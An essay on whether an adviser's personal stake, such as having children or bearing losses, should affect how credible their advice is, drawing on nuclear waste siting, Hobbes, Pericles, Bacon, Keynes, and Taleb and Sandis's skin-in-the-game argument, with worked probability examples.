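# Whether having a personal stake in an outcome affects credibility to advise on it

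## What it means to be heard, and what counts as a stake

People have long disagreed about whether an adviser's personal stake in a decision should affect how much weight their advice gets. An adviser here is someone who recommends a course of action to the person or body that will decide. A stake is anything the adviser stands to gain or lose from the outcome, personally or through children and other relatives, and exposure is the possible loss. Some people give more weight to advisers who will suffer if they are wrong, or trust only those advisers. Others hold that the quality of a reason doesn't depend on who offers it. The disagreement is sharpest over the long-term future, meaning the time after everyone now alive and their grandchildren have died, because hardly anyone who advises on it will live to see the result.

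Suppose a government asks an eighty-year-old geologist with no children where to bury nuclear waste that stays dangerous for 10,000 years. That figure comes from American regulation. For most US disposal sites, the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, limits how much radioactive material may escape during the 10,000 years after closure. Nobody can prove in advance that a site will stay within the limit, so the Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* require only a forecast, "a reasonable expectation, based upon performance assessments". *Endlager gesucht* (Deuker, 2026) reports that Germany's site must hold 1,750 containers for at least a million years, or more than 33,000 generations. The geologist will not live to see even the burial finished. Finland licensed the world's first repository for spent fuel in 2026, and according to Okdiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes*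 (2026), its operators expect to keep lowering capsules into the rock until the 2120s.

Should the government hear her? That depends on what hearing her would involve.

### Three senses of being heard

She might hand over a calculation of how fast groundwater would corrode through a copper canister. A younger colleague can rerun it and check it for mistakes without knowing her age. In this case she is offering an argument, meaning reasons that the listener can examine without relying on her word.

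More often the listener is a minister who cannot follow the adviser's calculation and must decide whether to believe her conclusion. A claim that he accepts on her word is testimony, and her credibility is how much her word should influence him when he cannot check her reasons. Facts about her then matter, such as where she trained, whether she has been right before and who pays her. The dispute is over whether he should also want to know if she has children.

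The farmer whose fields lie over the proposed site has a different sort of claim. He is entitled to speak at the hearing because he and his family will live with the result, even if he is wrong about the geology. The geologist may well not have that right. If she lives three hundred miles away and will be dead before the first canister arrives, she can hardly demand a vote on the ground that the site will change her life.

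So she can qualify on her argument, and perhaps on her word, without having any special claim to a say, and the farmer can be in the opposite position. A good deal of confusion comes from failing to keep these three apart. "She'll be dead, what does she care?" is relevant when someone claims a vote as an affected party, and it might be relevant when someone asks for trust. As a reply to the corrosion calculation, it is an ad hominem, because it cites only facts about the person making the claim.

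Whether something is argument or testimony depends on the listener. The same report is an argument to a geochemist, who can assess its reasoning, and testimony to the minister, who has to trust it. Even the geochemist takes some of the measurements on trust.

German law on the search for a waste site separates being heard from deciding, and expertise from having a stake. An 18-member committee that oversees the search may read the files, question the agencies and send recommendations to parliament, but, as Deuker notes, it may not decide anything. According to the National Citizens’ Oversight Committee's *The Committee* (2025), twelve members are recognised public figures and six are citizens, two of whom belong to the younger generation. Our geologist could take one of the twelve seats. The candidates listed in the Bundestag's notice of the latest election, *Wahl zum Nationalen Begleitgremium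 für die Endlager-Standortauswahl* (2025), include a former holder of a university chair in applied geology and a retired bishop. She could not take a youth seat, because the environment ministry's rules for choosing the citizen members, *Regelwerk zur Wahl von Bürgerinnen und Bürgern für das Nationale Begleitgremium*, define the young generation as people from 16 to 29. Seats are probably set aside for that age group because its members will live with the site for longer, not because they know more about rock.

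The same law also bars members from having any economic interest in the choice of site or in waste disposal in the broadest sense. Since one kind of stake qualifies a person for a seat and another disqualifies them, we need to distinguish kinds of stake before we can say whether advisers should have one.

### Kinds, sizes and directions of stake

An adviser who lives above a proposed nuclear waste site could die of a leak. She could make or lose money through a fee, shares in the operating company or the price of her house. Her reputation could suffer if she is a geologist who has argued for granite for forty years and the government picks clay. She may have children or grandchildren in the area, or be attached to a cause. An opponent of nuclear power has some reason to hope the waste problem stays unsolved, since it is among his best arguments, and a supporter has a similar reason to call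 it solved too early.

People very rarely have no stake at all in what they advise on. A childless woman of eighty, for example, still has a reputation, and quite possibly a cause she wants to advance. People who say that an adviser has no stake usually mean that she lacks the kind they care about, most often children or many years left to live.

The size of a stake depends on the possible loss multiplied by its probability, compared with the gain from saying yes. Suppose a consultant earns €200,000 if the site opens and would forfeit €1 million if it leaked within his lifetime. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 for a mediocre site, his expected loss is €100. Although the penalty is five times his fee, it gives him almost no reason to be careful.

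In *Besetzung des Nationalen Begleitgremiums* (2019), the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, which does legal research for members of parliament, read the ban on economic interests as covering even slight conflicts. It based this reading on general administrative law, which keeps an official out of any case in which he could directly gain or lose. It also quoted a 1984 ruling of the Federal Administrative Court that such rules serve to avoid the mere appearance of partiality. Anyone who thinks that having something to lose makes an adviser trustworthy will probably find this backwards, because it excludes the official who would suffer from a bad decision as well as the one who would profit from it.

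The lawyers have a point, though, because the direction of a stake matters. A stake is aligned when the adviser gains or loses along with the people she advises. It creates a conflict of interest when she would gain by recommending something other than what serves them. Suppose a grandmother's grandchildren live in a valley above the country's best rock for storing waste. If the valley's residents ask her advice, her stake is aligned with theirs. If the national government asks on behalf of everyone, she has a strong reason to find fault with the rock so that the waste goes to another valley. She loves her grandchildren equally in both cases. The kind and size of a stake therefore can't settle whether it is aligned, because that also depends on who is asking for advice.

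### Hobbes on counsel

Thomas Hobbes began his chapter on good counsellors in *Leviathan* (1651) by separating counsel from command. Someone who commands says "do this" and gives no reason beyond his own will. Hobbes thought that everyone's will aims at some good to himself, so a command serves the person who gives it. Someone who counsels also says "do this", but bases his reasons on the benefit to the listener. Hobbes added that the counsellor claims to seek only the listener's good, "whatsoever he intendeth". People ask about an adviser's stake because what he intends may differ from what he claims.

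Hobbes draws two conclusions from the definition. Nobody is obliged to take counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. And nobody has a right to be another person's counsellor. Hobbes thought that anyone who demands that right wants to learn the other's plans or to get something for himself. The farmer could answer this apparent denial of his right to a say by saying that he isn't offering counsel. He speaks openly for his own benefit, not the government's, and Hobbes's two categories don't cover that.

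Hobbes's first condition for a good counsellor is that "his ends and interest be not inconsistent with the ends and interest" of the person he counsels. He rules out conflicting interests but nowhere requires a stake. A landowner hoping to sell the site fails the condition. A father of five whose fortunes depend on the country's passes it, and so does the childless geologist who gains nothing either way.

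*The Inconvenience of the Legislator's Two Persons*, Slomp's study of Hobbes's views on rulers and their advisers, observes that regard for someone else's good fits badly with Hobbes's picture of human nature. If everyone pursues some good to himself, it is hard to see why an adviser with nothing riding on the listener's welfare would take much trouble over it. The safest counsellor ought then to be one whose interests coincide with the listener's. Hobbes did not say this about counsellors, but he came close to saying it about kings. In Slomp's reading, he held that a ruler's good and the people's good cannot be separated, so the ruler's stake is already aligned with theirs and about as large as it can be. Rulers still govern badly, chiefly because they misjudge where their interest lies, and counsellors are the remedy because they know more. If that is right, then in Hobbes's scheme the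 adviser contributes judgement to a decision-maker who already has the stake.

Much of the rest of the chapter concerns competence. Hobbes holds that a person is fit to give counsel only in business that he has both practised and thought hard about, except where infallible rules exist, as geometry supplies them for engines and buildings. There, someone who has learned the rule gives better counsel than any amount of experience could. Slomp suspects that Hobbes was recommending himself, since he believed he had demonstrated the rules of politics in an earlier book. A few such rules apply to nuclear waste. Half of any quantity of plutonium-239 decays in about 24,000 years, so the fraction left after *t* years is 2 to the power of −*t*/24,000, and about three quarters remains after 10,000 years. A nineteen-year-old student who knows the formula can advise on that point as well as the geologist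 can, whether or not either of them has children.

Where there is no rule to apply, Hobbes preferred the adviser with the most experience in that particular kind of business. This is of limited use for a nuclear waste repository, because Finland's is the first of its type with permission to operate, and nobody has experience of keeping anything shut for 10,000 years. A geologist knows a great deal about how rock behaves over such periods, but she has neither a rule nor experience to tell her whether people will be drilling there in the year 7000. On that question, the listener must again consider what sort of person she is.

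Hobbes also thought that a counsellor who presses his advice with great vehemence must be serving his own ends, since the listener never asked for the vehemence. He called such a man corrupt, "bribed by [his] own interest", but held that his advice may still be good, just as an unjust judge can pass a just sentence for a reward. A listener who can test the advice may therefore use it, whatever he thinks of the man. This is partly why Hobbes wanted rulers to hear their counsellors one at a time, where they could interrupt and examine the reasons. He also held that someone who has asked for advice cannot fairly punish the person who gave it, which conflicts with the modern skin-in-the-game rule that advisers should share in the losses when they are wrong.

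### What a stake could be evidence of

The minister who cannot follow the calculation needs some other way to judge the geologist. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* lists three qualities he might look for, which make people believe a speaker apart from any proof: good sense, good moral character and goodwill towards the audience. Aristotle based the list on the ways advice goes wrong. An adviser may lack sense and form a false opinion. He may see the truth but not say it because he is a bad man. Or he may be sensible and upright but not care enough about his listeners to recommend what he knows to be best. Aristotle claimed that there are no other cases. He also thought a speaker's character counts most where exact knowledge is out of reach, as with a 10,000-year forecast.

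A stake is poor evidence of good sense. Plenty of people with everything to lose misjudge their situation, as Hobbes's kings did. Having a stake might lead an adviser to study harder over time, but that claim needs its own evidence. Whether a stake is evidence of character depends largely on how the adviser came to have it. Happening to have grandchildren shows nothing about her honesty or confidence, but choosing to put her savings behind her recommendation is some evidence that she is honest, or at least confident.

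A stake most plausibly affects credibility through goodwill. An adviser with an aligned stake has a reason to recommend what is best for her listeners even if she cares nothing for them, because she will share the result. The stake does not show that she has goodwill, but it partly substitutes for it. It can also partly substitute for good character, since lying to her listeners would hurt her as well. A conflict of interest, by contrast, gives even a fairly decent adviser a motive to shade the truth.

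Having no stake does neither of these things. It removes one reason to trust an adviser and one reason to suspect them, so the minister must look for other evidence of goodwill.

### The exclusion thesis

The view that advisers need a stake has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, people with nothing to lose should not advise or be heard at all. Thucydides has Pericles say something close to this about men without children. In the weak form, people with no stake should be heard, but the listener should give their advice less weight.

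Both forms change considerably depending on whether being heard means having one's arguments considered or having a right to a say. In the first sense, the strong form would require the government to reject a correct corrosion calculation on learning that its author had no children, which is hard to defend. The strong form is much more natural in the second sense, because a right based on being affected does lapse for people who aren't affected, but it then has nothing to do with whether their advice is good.

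The real disagreement between the two forms is about testimony. Suppose the geologist would call a site safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 30% of the time when it is not. She is then three times as likely to call a site safe if it is safe, so a minister who began at even odds should move to 75% when she does. On the weak form, her lack of a stake lowers that ratio somewhat, perhaps to two, which would leave him at 67%. On the strong form, the ratio has to fall to one, so he learns nothing from her testimony and stays at 50%. That is a very strong claim about someone who has studied rock for half a century, since it is true only if lacking a stake makes her as likely to call an unsafe site safe as a safe one.

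The weak form is easier to believe, though it needs a comparison to mean anything. The geologist may deserve a little less trust than an equally able colleague with an aligned stake, but she probably deserves more than an equally able colleague with shares in the company that will dig the hole. The discount should also shrink as the minister learns other things about her, for instance that she once published findings that lost her a client.

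## The case for advisers with children

The best-known statement of the exclusion thesis is in the speech that Pericles, the leading politician of Athens, gave in the winter of 431 BC at the public funeral for Athenians killed in the first year of their war with Sparta. Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* gives the speech in the historian's own words. Pericles urged the bereaved parents to have more children if they were still young enough. New children would help them forget the ones they had lost, and would keep the city populated and make it safer. He explained that men with no children to risk cannot give fair advice, because they do not share equally in the danger.

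Pericles made the remark in passing while urging parents to have more children. He wasn't proposing a rule about who could speak, and he turned at once to the parents who were too old to have more. He told them to count their happy years as gain, to remember that the rest would be short, and to take comfort in their sons' fame. If the remark is true, though, a man whose only son has just died for Athens is no longer fit to advise the city, an implication Pericles didn't mention to his audience.

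How strong a claim Pericles made in Thucydides depends on the translation. Charles Forster Smith's, from 1919, gives the strong form of the exclusion thesis, that the childless "cannot possibly offer fair and impartial counsel". Henry Dale's, from the 1850s, likewise has "it is not possible". Thomas Hobbes's, from 1629, gives the weak form, that it is only "not likely that they should equally give good counsel to the state".

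The Greek supports Smith and Dale, since *ou gar hoion te* means "it is not possible". Classical Wisdom's newsletter essay *Do You Need Children to Care About the Future?* lists Hobbes among the philosophers who had no children. Explaining his translation by that fact would be an ad hominem, and anyone who reads Greek can check the translation directly.

### A law about speakers' children

The Athenians may have put something like Pericles' idea into law. In 323 BC the orator Demosthenes stood trial for taking 20 talents of the gold that Harpalus, Alexander the Great's runaway treasurer, had brought to Athens. In *Against Demosthenes*, a speech for the prosecution, Dinarchus said the laws required any orator or general who wanted the people's confidence to have children lawfully, own land within the borders and give "all the lawful pledges". He accused Demosthenes of having sold his father's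 land and of claiming children who were not his own.

An Athenian orator was an adviser in almost exactly the sense used here. Hansen (1983) explains in *The Athenian 'Politicians', 403-322 B.C.* that the city's political leaders made proposals and left every decision to the citizens who turned up to vote.

The complaint about children was partly about oaths. A note to the English translation explains that an Athenian could swear to his innocence by calling down curses on his children if he lied. A man who swore on somebody else's children did not put his own at risk. Dinarchus made a similar point about money, saying that Demosthenes had taken more than 150 talents from the Persian king and from his dealings with Alexander, yet had no declared property in the city, as though he had no confidence in his own policies. Land can't be carried abroad, and a man with young children finds it harder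 to flee. Pericles thought that fathers judge a risk more fairly, whereas Dinarchus wanted an adviser's children and property to serve as security for his conduct.

Hansen takes the law to be genuine but doubts that the Athenians enforced it strictly, though he admits that nobody knows. A spurious constitution attributed to the early lawgiver Draco applies a similar requirement to generals and cavalry commanders, and a much-disputed decree attributed to Themistocles applies one to the captains of warships. Dinarchus is therefore the only reliable source, though he was paraphrasing the law to get someone convicted.

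Demosthenes' own career suggests that Hansen is right to doubt the law. His only child, a daughter, died in 336 BC, and he went on advising the Athenians for about thirteen years. If the law had really barred him, one of his many enemies would probably have used it long before a bribery trial. Other Athenian tests of fitness also don't mention having children. In a speech against Aristogiton, Dinarchus listed what the Athenians used to ask before they gave someone public office: whether he treated his parents well, had served in the field, had an ancestral cult and paid his taxes. The law on the scrutiny of speakers, which Hansen quotes from the orator Aeschines, excluded men who beat their parents, dodged military service, threw away their shields, prostituted themselves or ran through their inheritance.

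Some modern readers have made the rule stricter than the evidence supports. In a footnote to the funeral speech, Smith cites the historian Alfred Zimmern for the claim that, according to Dinarchus, no man could speak in the assembly until he had a legitimate son. But Dinarchus mentioned children rather than sons, and he was describing what a man needed before he could claim to lead, not before he could speak.

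### How a stake could make advice fair

Pericles left most of his argument unstated. It seems to need four premises:

1. In a war, much of what a city stands to lose is its citizens' children.
2. A citizen without children therefore stands to lose less than his neighbours do.
3. People who recommend a course of action weigh a possible loss by how much of it would fall on them.
4. Advice is fair only if the adviser gives the loss the weight that it has for the citizens as a whole.

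If all four are true, a childless citizen will underrate the loss, and his advice won't be fair.

Pericles claimed that a man becomes impartial by having the same stake in the result as everyone else. This is an odd argument, because people usually call an adviser impartial when she has no stake in it. The Greek words that Smith translates as "fair and impartial" mean roughly "equal or just", so Pericles was arguing that men give equal counsel because they share the risk equally.

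An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose 1,000 citizens must decide whether to fight, of whom 900 have sons and 100 are childless. Winning is worth 4 to each citizen. Each loses 1 from the risk to his own life, and each father loses another 5 from the risk to his sons. A father then expects to end up 2 worse off, and a childless man 3 better off. The citizens lose 1,500 in total, so war is a bad idea for the city. A selfish father will rightly advise peace, while an equally selfish childless man will advise war.

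Now suppose that only 300 of the 1,000 have sons. Each man's position is the same as before, but the total is now a gain of 1,500. The selfish father still advises peace, and by this sum he is now wrong. His advice was good in the first city because he was typical of it, not because of the size of his stake. By the same reasoning, a man with four sons of military age, in a city where most men have one, will be too keen on peace to be fair. The argument therefore supports a mixture of advisers with and without children where many people have none, rather than parents as such.

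The second premise seems odd at a funeral for soldiers. According to Smith's footnote, an Athenian was almost certain to be married by thirty, which suggests that many soldiers in their twenties were not. Some of the men Pericles was burying had probably risked and lost their own lives without having any children to risk.

The third premise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the speech, which praises men for giving up their lives for the city. Anyone capable of that does not weigh losses by how much falls on him. A defender of Pericles could reply that such devotion is rare, and that a city does better to take advice from people who can advise well without it. This is reasonable, but it supports only the weak form of the claim, as in Hobbes's translation.

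Another version of the argument doesn't assume selfishness. In the Classical Wisdom essay, a mother says that after she had a daughter, 2055 stopped being a random number and became the year when her daughter would be the age she is now, perhaps thinking about 2095 in the same way. On this account, having a child makes a parent notice a period she would otherwise have ignored, but gives her no new reason to be honest or careful. An adviser who never thinks about 2095 is unlikely to say anything useful about it. Still, this is one mother's report, and it would take surveys to find out whether parents in general think further ahead.

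### Bacon on both sides

Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher, had no children and argued both ways. In *Essay 8, Of Marriage and Single Life*, he wrote that a man with a wife and children "hath given hostages to fortune", because a family gets in the way of great enterprises, "either of virtue or mischief". If so, a parent will be slower to recommend a reckless war, but also slower to recommend an overdue reform. Bacon added that the works of greatest merit to the public came from unmarried or childless men, who gave the public their affection and money. But he thought it reasonable that parents should care most about future times, to which they must hand over their children, "their dearest pledges".

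Bacon claimed in *Of Parents and Children* that "the care of posterity is most in them, that have no posterity". He reasoned that childless men try to leave behind an image of their minds because they have left none of their bodies.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Bacon's remark about parents' care for the future describes a motive they have good reason to feel, while his remark about noble works describes what people had done. A man with no heirs has to leave his fortune to somebody, so a college may get the money even if he cared no more about posterity than an ordinary father does. Bacon also gave no count of the childless men who founded nothing, though he knew they existed. He wrote that some single men's thoughts "do end with themselves", and that some fathers regard their children as mere expenses.

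Bacon's best support for Pericles' side is his point that unmarried men can leave more easily. He thought they make the best friends, masters and servants, but not always the best subjects, because they are "light to run away" and almost all fugitives are single. An adviser who can leave when the policy fails has less at stake than one who must stay, and Dinarchus had the same worry about Demosthenes. Bacon also believed that a family teaches tenderness, and that single men make good inquisitors because they lack it. He thought marriage made no difference for judges and magistrates, since a corrupt one without a wife would have a servant "five times worse" than a wife.

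### Keynes and the long run

A modern test case for the argument is the economist John Maynard Keynes. In *John Maynard Keynes*, an obituary essay for the *American Economic Review*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter (1946) wrote, "He was childless and his philosophy of life was essentially a short-run philosophy." Schumpeter was explaining why Keynes had recommended managing the currency in *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923), which contains the line that in the long run we are all dead.

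The essay, reprinted in Schumpeter's collection *Ten Great Economists*, offers other explanations on the same pages. Britain had come out of the First World War poorer, with taxes and wages too high for vigorous growth and no prospect of changing either. Monetary policy seemed to be the only tool left. The dates don't support the childlessness theory either. Keynes was about forty when he published the *Tract* in 1923, two years before he married Lydia Lopokova, so he couldn't have known then that he would never be a father.

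In May 2013 the historian Niall Ferguson revived the idea when he suggested at an investment conference in California that Keynes had been indifferent to the long run because he was gay and had no children. Ferguson apologised within days, saying that people without children obviously care about future generations too, and that he had forgotten that Keynes's wife had a miscarriage. The miscarriage is relevant if having children matters because it shows that a person cares about the future, since wanting a child shows that too, but not if it matters because a parent has something to lose, as Pericles thought.

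Heller replied to the dispute by pointing out, in *Schumpeter like Keynes was childless*, that Schumpeter had no children either. Yet Schumpeter took a long-run view. The management writer Peter Drucker even called him the right guide for an age of short-run politics, because he insisted on thinking through how today's expedients affect the future. His example refutes the claim that childless people always neglect the long run, but not the claim that they tend to. Two economists are too few to show a tendency in either direction.

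Keynes also had a reason for his view, which a listener can examine without knowing anything about his family. In a passage that Heller quotes, he argued that people should hardly ever give up something good now "for a doubtful advantage in the future". Someone who cares a great deal about his great-grandchildren could agree with Keynes if he thinks that nobody can predict what will help them. To rebut Keynes, a critic would need to show that some distant benefits are less doubtful than Keynes supposed.

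Keynes was also interested in future people. Heller points out that he was a director of the Eugenics Society and thought that the community might one day have to attend to the "innate quality" of its future members. His example is a reason not to treat concern for posterity as a sign of good advice.

Schumpeter himself blamed attachment for the worst bias he found in Keynes. In *Ten Great Economists*, on the page before the remark about childlessness, he wrote that Keynes's patriotism was so genuine that it was subconscious, and that it distorted his thinking. In Schumpeter's view, Keynes treated whatever was wise for England at the moment as wise for all times and places. Keynes's attachment gave him an aligned stake when he advised the English, but Schumpeter thought the same advice became poisonous when other countries took it.

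### Vance and the childless politicians

In July 2021 J. D. Vance, then running for the US Senate in Ohio, told the TV host Tucker Carlson that "childless cat ladies" were running the country. He named Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and asked what sense it made to hand the country to people with no direct stake in it. That month he also suggested that parents should have extra votes. The interview spread widely in 2024, when he was the Republican vice-presidential candidate. Vance then said he had been sarcastic and that his real target was a party he considered hostile to families.

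Harris's defenders answered that she had helped to bring up two stepchildren. They accepted Vance's rule and argued that she met it, much as Demosthenes might have done by producing a son in court. Counting stepchildren also makes the rule harder to apply, because there is no obvious reason to stop there. Bacon remarked that Italians made little difference between children and nephews, and that a nephew sometimes resembles his uncle more than his own father. If nephews count, few people would fail the rule.

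Buttigieg, who had adopted twins since the interview, rejected the rule. He told the Democratic convention in August 2024 that he had no children when he served in Afghanistan, and neither did many of those who went on missions with him, but that their commitment to the country's future was still physical. His argument also applies to the young men at whose funeral Pericles spoke.

Vance's complaint is more convincing about politicians as a group than about any one of them. If nobody in a cabinet had ever looked after a child, it might well close the schools without seeing what that would do to working parents, and no colleague would be there to tell them. That is a reason to have some parents in the cabinet, but it isn't a reason to distrust Harris.

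### Everyone's future or one family's

Even if parents do care more about the future, they may care mainly about their own children's share of it. Bacon thought that the single life suited clergymen because charity "will hardly water the ground, where it must first fill a pool", meaning that a family takes up charity that might otherwise reach others. A few years after the funeral speech, the Athenian assembly voted to kill every adult man in the rebel city of Mytilene and to enslave the women and children, though it spared most of them the next day. Most of the voters presumably had children, which may have made them fairer to one another but did not make them fair to the families of Mytilene.

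Plato, who was also childless, proposed an extreme solution in book 5 of the *Republic*. The guardians who rule and defend his ideal city have no private families. They hold their children in common, and no parent knows which child is theirs. Plato feared that guardians with separate households would each take home whatever they could get, and that this would divide the city. A guardian who might be the father of any boy of the right age has no reason to favour one over another.

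Plato does not entirely reject Pericles' view. Plato's guardians have children, and he counted on them to treat the whole younger generation as family. They still have a stake in the next generation, but they can't favor their own children because they don't know which ones are theirs.

Aristotle replied in the *Politics* that people take least care of what they share with the most people. If a thousand boys are all sons of every guardian, the guardians will neglect them all equally, and a boy would be better off as one guardian's real cousin than as a son shared by all of them. If he is right, a parent's concern is strong partly because it is narrow, and an adviser can't extend it to a whole population without weakening it.

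The case for advisers with children depends largely on whether one family can escape a danger that others can't. A rich minister with three children can protect them from a leaking waste repository by insisting on a better design, but he can also buy a house at the other end of the country, which is easier and doesn't help anyone else. The law that Dinarchus described, which required land as well as children, made more sense than a test of parenthood alone, because a leader with land had a reason to protect the place where his children lived. Pericles' argument is strongest when a government is considering a war and will conscript everyone's sons on the same terms, and weakest when the government must choose which valley will take the waste, because every parent in the room then has a reason to suggest somebody else's valley.

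## The case for advisers who lose when they are wrong

Dinarchus wanted an Athenian leader's children and land to serve as security for his conduct. A more general version of this idea requires only that advisers lose something when their advice goes wrong. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and Constantine Sandis, a philosopher, gave it a well-known modern defence in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013). Their rule is that anyone whose actions might harm other people must be exposed to some harm too, in every context. They call this having skin in the game.

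Their model is a law in Hammurabi's code, written in Babylon about 3,800 years ago. If a badly built house collapsed and killed its owner, the builder had to die. The rest of the passage, reprinted in Mount Royal University's *Building Codes Where Strict In 1772 BCE* (2014), required the death of the builder's son if the collapse killed the owner's son. If it killed a slave, the builder owed the owner another of equal value. He also had to replace any property the collapse destroyed and rebuild the house at his own expense.

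Taleb and Sandis call the death penalty for the builder "the best risk-management rule ever". A builder knows more about a house than his client does and can save money where the client won't look, especially in the foundations. Inspection doesn't solve the problem, because hiding a fault is easier than finding one. But a builder who may die for a weak foundation has a reason to build it properly even if nobody checks.

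They would accept a sum of money large enough to deter in place of the law's literal punishment. They cite a discussion in the Talmud of what "an eye for an eye" could mean if the offender were already blind, since he could then blind other people with impunity. The law about sons has the same flaw, because a builder without a son would risk nothing under it.

### From builders to forecasters

Taleb and Sandis argue that advice can be harmful even though an adviser, unlike a builder, does not cause the harm himself. Their reason is that people take more risks after they have seen a numerical prediction. Hammurabi's laws also punished people for what they said. According to Fordham University's *Ancient History Sourcebook*, a witness who testified falsely was put to death, and a judge who made a mistake paid a heavy fine and permanently lost his post.

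Taleb and Sandis recommend ignoring what forecasters say and considering only what they have done with their own money, or have committed to doing. Taleb advises forecasters to "tell them what you have in your portfolio". This recommendation applies the strong form of the exclusion thesis to testimony. On this view, a forecast should be given no weight if the forecaster would lose nothing by being wrong. No government has to enforce this, since listeners can ignore forecasters who would not lose by being wrong.

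Taleb and Sandis are harsher on economists, and would stop them from teaching practitioners, because economists don't lose their jobs when their models hurt people. Taleb and Sandis also endorse the campaigner Ralph Nader's proposal that anyone who votes for a war should subject themselves or their own relatives to the draft.

### Deterrence and filtering

Exposure to losses could improve advice in two ways. It could deter an adviser who is tempted to hide a risk. Economists call this temptation moral hazard, the tendency to take greater risks when others bear the losses. Exposure could also filter out advisers who don't see the risk. Taleb and Sandis compare them to bad drivers, who eventually crash and stop endangering everyone else. Similarly, an unskilled forecaster who bets on his own forecasts will go bankrupt. Taleb and Sandis expect exposure to deter dishonesty quickly, but to remove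 incompetent advisers only in the long run.

Taleb later put more weight on filtering out people who are prone to mistakes. In his 2018 book *Skin in the Game*, he says that people don't learn much from their mistakes. Instead, "it is the system that learns", by eliminating those who are prone to making them. The economist Arnold Kling quotes this passage in his review, *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*.

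If the risk of loss deters bad advice, a listener has some reason to trust an adviser who stands to lose today. If it only drives bad advisers out over time, he learns nothing from a newcomer's exposure and should look for people who have been exposed for years and are still in business.

Suppose 50 good advisers each have a 2% chance of ruin every year, and 50 bad ones have a 20% chance. After ten years, about 41 good ones and 5 bad ones are left. A client who picks a survivor at random will get a good adviser almost nine times in ten, even without understanding their advice. Now suppose the yearly chance of ruin is 0.1% for the good advisers and 1% for the bad ones. Even after thirty years, about 49 good ones and 37 bad ones are left, and the client's chance of picking a good one is only 57%.

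Filtering therefore works well for driving, where bad drivers crash fairly often, but badly for the "tail events" in the paper's title, which are extreme outcomes too rare to show up in most people's records. For those, the case for exposure has to rest mainly on deterrence.

### How a share of the gains rewards hidden risk

Taleb and Sandis support the case for deterrence with a calculation. In it, an adviser recommends the same scheme every round, and each time the scheme makes a gain with probability *F* and a loss otherwise. He gets a share *g* of every gain and pays nothing towards losses, but the client dismisses him after the first loss.

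The chance of exactly *n* gains followed by a loss is *F*ⁿ × (1 − *F*). Averaging over every possible *n*, he can expect *F*/(1 − *F*) gains before he is out of a job. His expected total pay is therefore about

*g* × (average gain) × *F*/(1 − *F*).

This formula doesn't include the size of the loss, so the adviser can raise his pay by making losses rarer, even if each one becomes so large that the client would do better without him.

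Suppose he gets a tenth of the gains, so that *g* = 0.1, and can recommend either of two schemes.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a gain each round | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Size of a gain | 2 | 1 |
| Size of a loss | 1 | 25 |
| Average result per round | +1.1 | −0.3 |
| Adviser's expected total pay, with no share of losses | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Adviser's average result per round, with a tenth of losses | +0.11 | −0.03 |

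Scheme A lasts 3.3 rounds on average, counting the one that ends it, and makes about 3.7 in total before the adviser's fees. By the same measures, scheme B lasts 20 rounds and loses 6, yet the adviser expects to earn four times as much from B as from A.

The client would also find it hard to tell from experience that B is the bad scheme, because B has a 60% chance of ten gains in a row, while A has less than a 3% chance. Taleb and Sandis show that this happens with lopsided risks in general. In one standard distribution with rare, very large losses, more than nine results in ten are better than the true average. The adviser and the client may both be unable to estimate the chance of disaster, but the adviser knows which disasters he won't have to pay for.

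Success makes things worse, because clients give more money to an adviser who has made gains. If the client puts in 10% more after every gain, the adviser's expected pay over up to 20 rounds rises from 0.47 to 0.61 under A, but from 1.2 to 3.0 under B. The eventual loss from B also tends to be larger. Taleb and Sandis give the example of IndyMac, an American mortgage lender that took bigger and bigger risks until it failed in the subprime crisis.

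They believe company managers are in the same position as this adviser. A manager who loses money keeps his earlier bonuses. By their figures, American shareholders lost up to $2 trillion between 2000 and 2010, compared with what they would have had in cash or government debt, while managers collected more than $400 billion.

The risk of dismissal already gives the adviser something to lose, but in this example it is part of the problem. He expects to earn 0.14 from A and 0.095 from B in each round, and prefers B only because it will keep him in his job longer. A penalty that is the same for small and large losses encourages advisers to choose schemes that fail rarely but catastrophically.

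### Sharing the losses

The remedy is to make the penalty grow with the loss. If the adviser bears a tenth of the losses as well as getting a tenth of the gains, he expects a tenth of the average result. That is +0.11 a round from A and −0.03 from B, so he will recommend A, which is also better for the client. Hammurabi's penalties also grew with the damage, from replacing property up to death, but they could not go beyond the builder's death, however many people were in the house.

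Most advisers reach their limit much sooner, and the larger the possible loss, the smaller the share of it any one person can pay. Suppose the adviser spends his fees as he gets them and never has more than 1 to lose. A tenth of B's loss is 2.5, but he can pay only 1, so he now expects to make 0.045 a round by recommending B. If the client still dismisses him at the first loss, he expects a total of 0.9 from B and only 0.37 from A, so he will go back to recommending B.

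It also matters which mistakes an adviser is penalized for. A builder who fears execution can protect himself by making every wall three times as thick as necessary, at the client's expense. Similarly, a geologist who loses money only if an approved site leaks can avoid any loss by rejecting every site. The waste would then stay above ground, where it might be more dangerous, and she would lose no money.

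Even a well-designed penalty may not filter out people with no skill. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) considers a skilled fund manager who beats a safe investment by 10% a year. An unskilled manager can imitate his results by selling what amounts to insurance against unlikely market events. The premiums look like profit until one of the events wipes out the fund. Foster and Young calculate that the imitator has about a 39% chance of lasting ten years. If he starts with $100 million and charges normal hedge-fund fees, he can expect to earn more than $40 million, compared with more than $80 million for the skilled manager.

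Making the imitator invest in his own fund doesn't deter him. His gamble breaks even on average, so his own stake has no expected cost, and he still collects fees from everyone else. A share of the losses did deter the adviser from Scheme B, because that scheme lost money on average.

Foster and Young then suppose that each manager must put down a deposit and forfeit it if the fund fails. The skilled manager could have invested that money himself and made $1.59 on every dollar over ten years, so he will take the job only if his fees exceed $1.59 per dollar of deposit. The imitator has a 39% chance of earning the fees and a 61% chance of losing the deposit, so the gamble is worth taking under the same condition. A deposit large enough to keep out the imitator will therefore keep out the skilled manager too.

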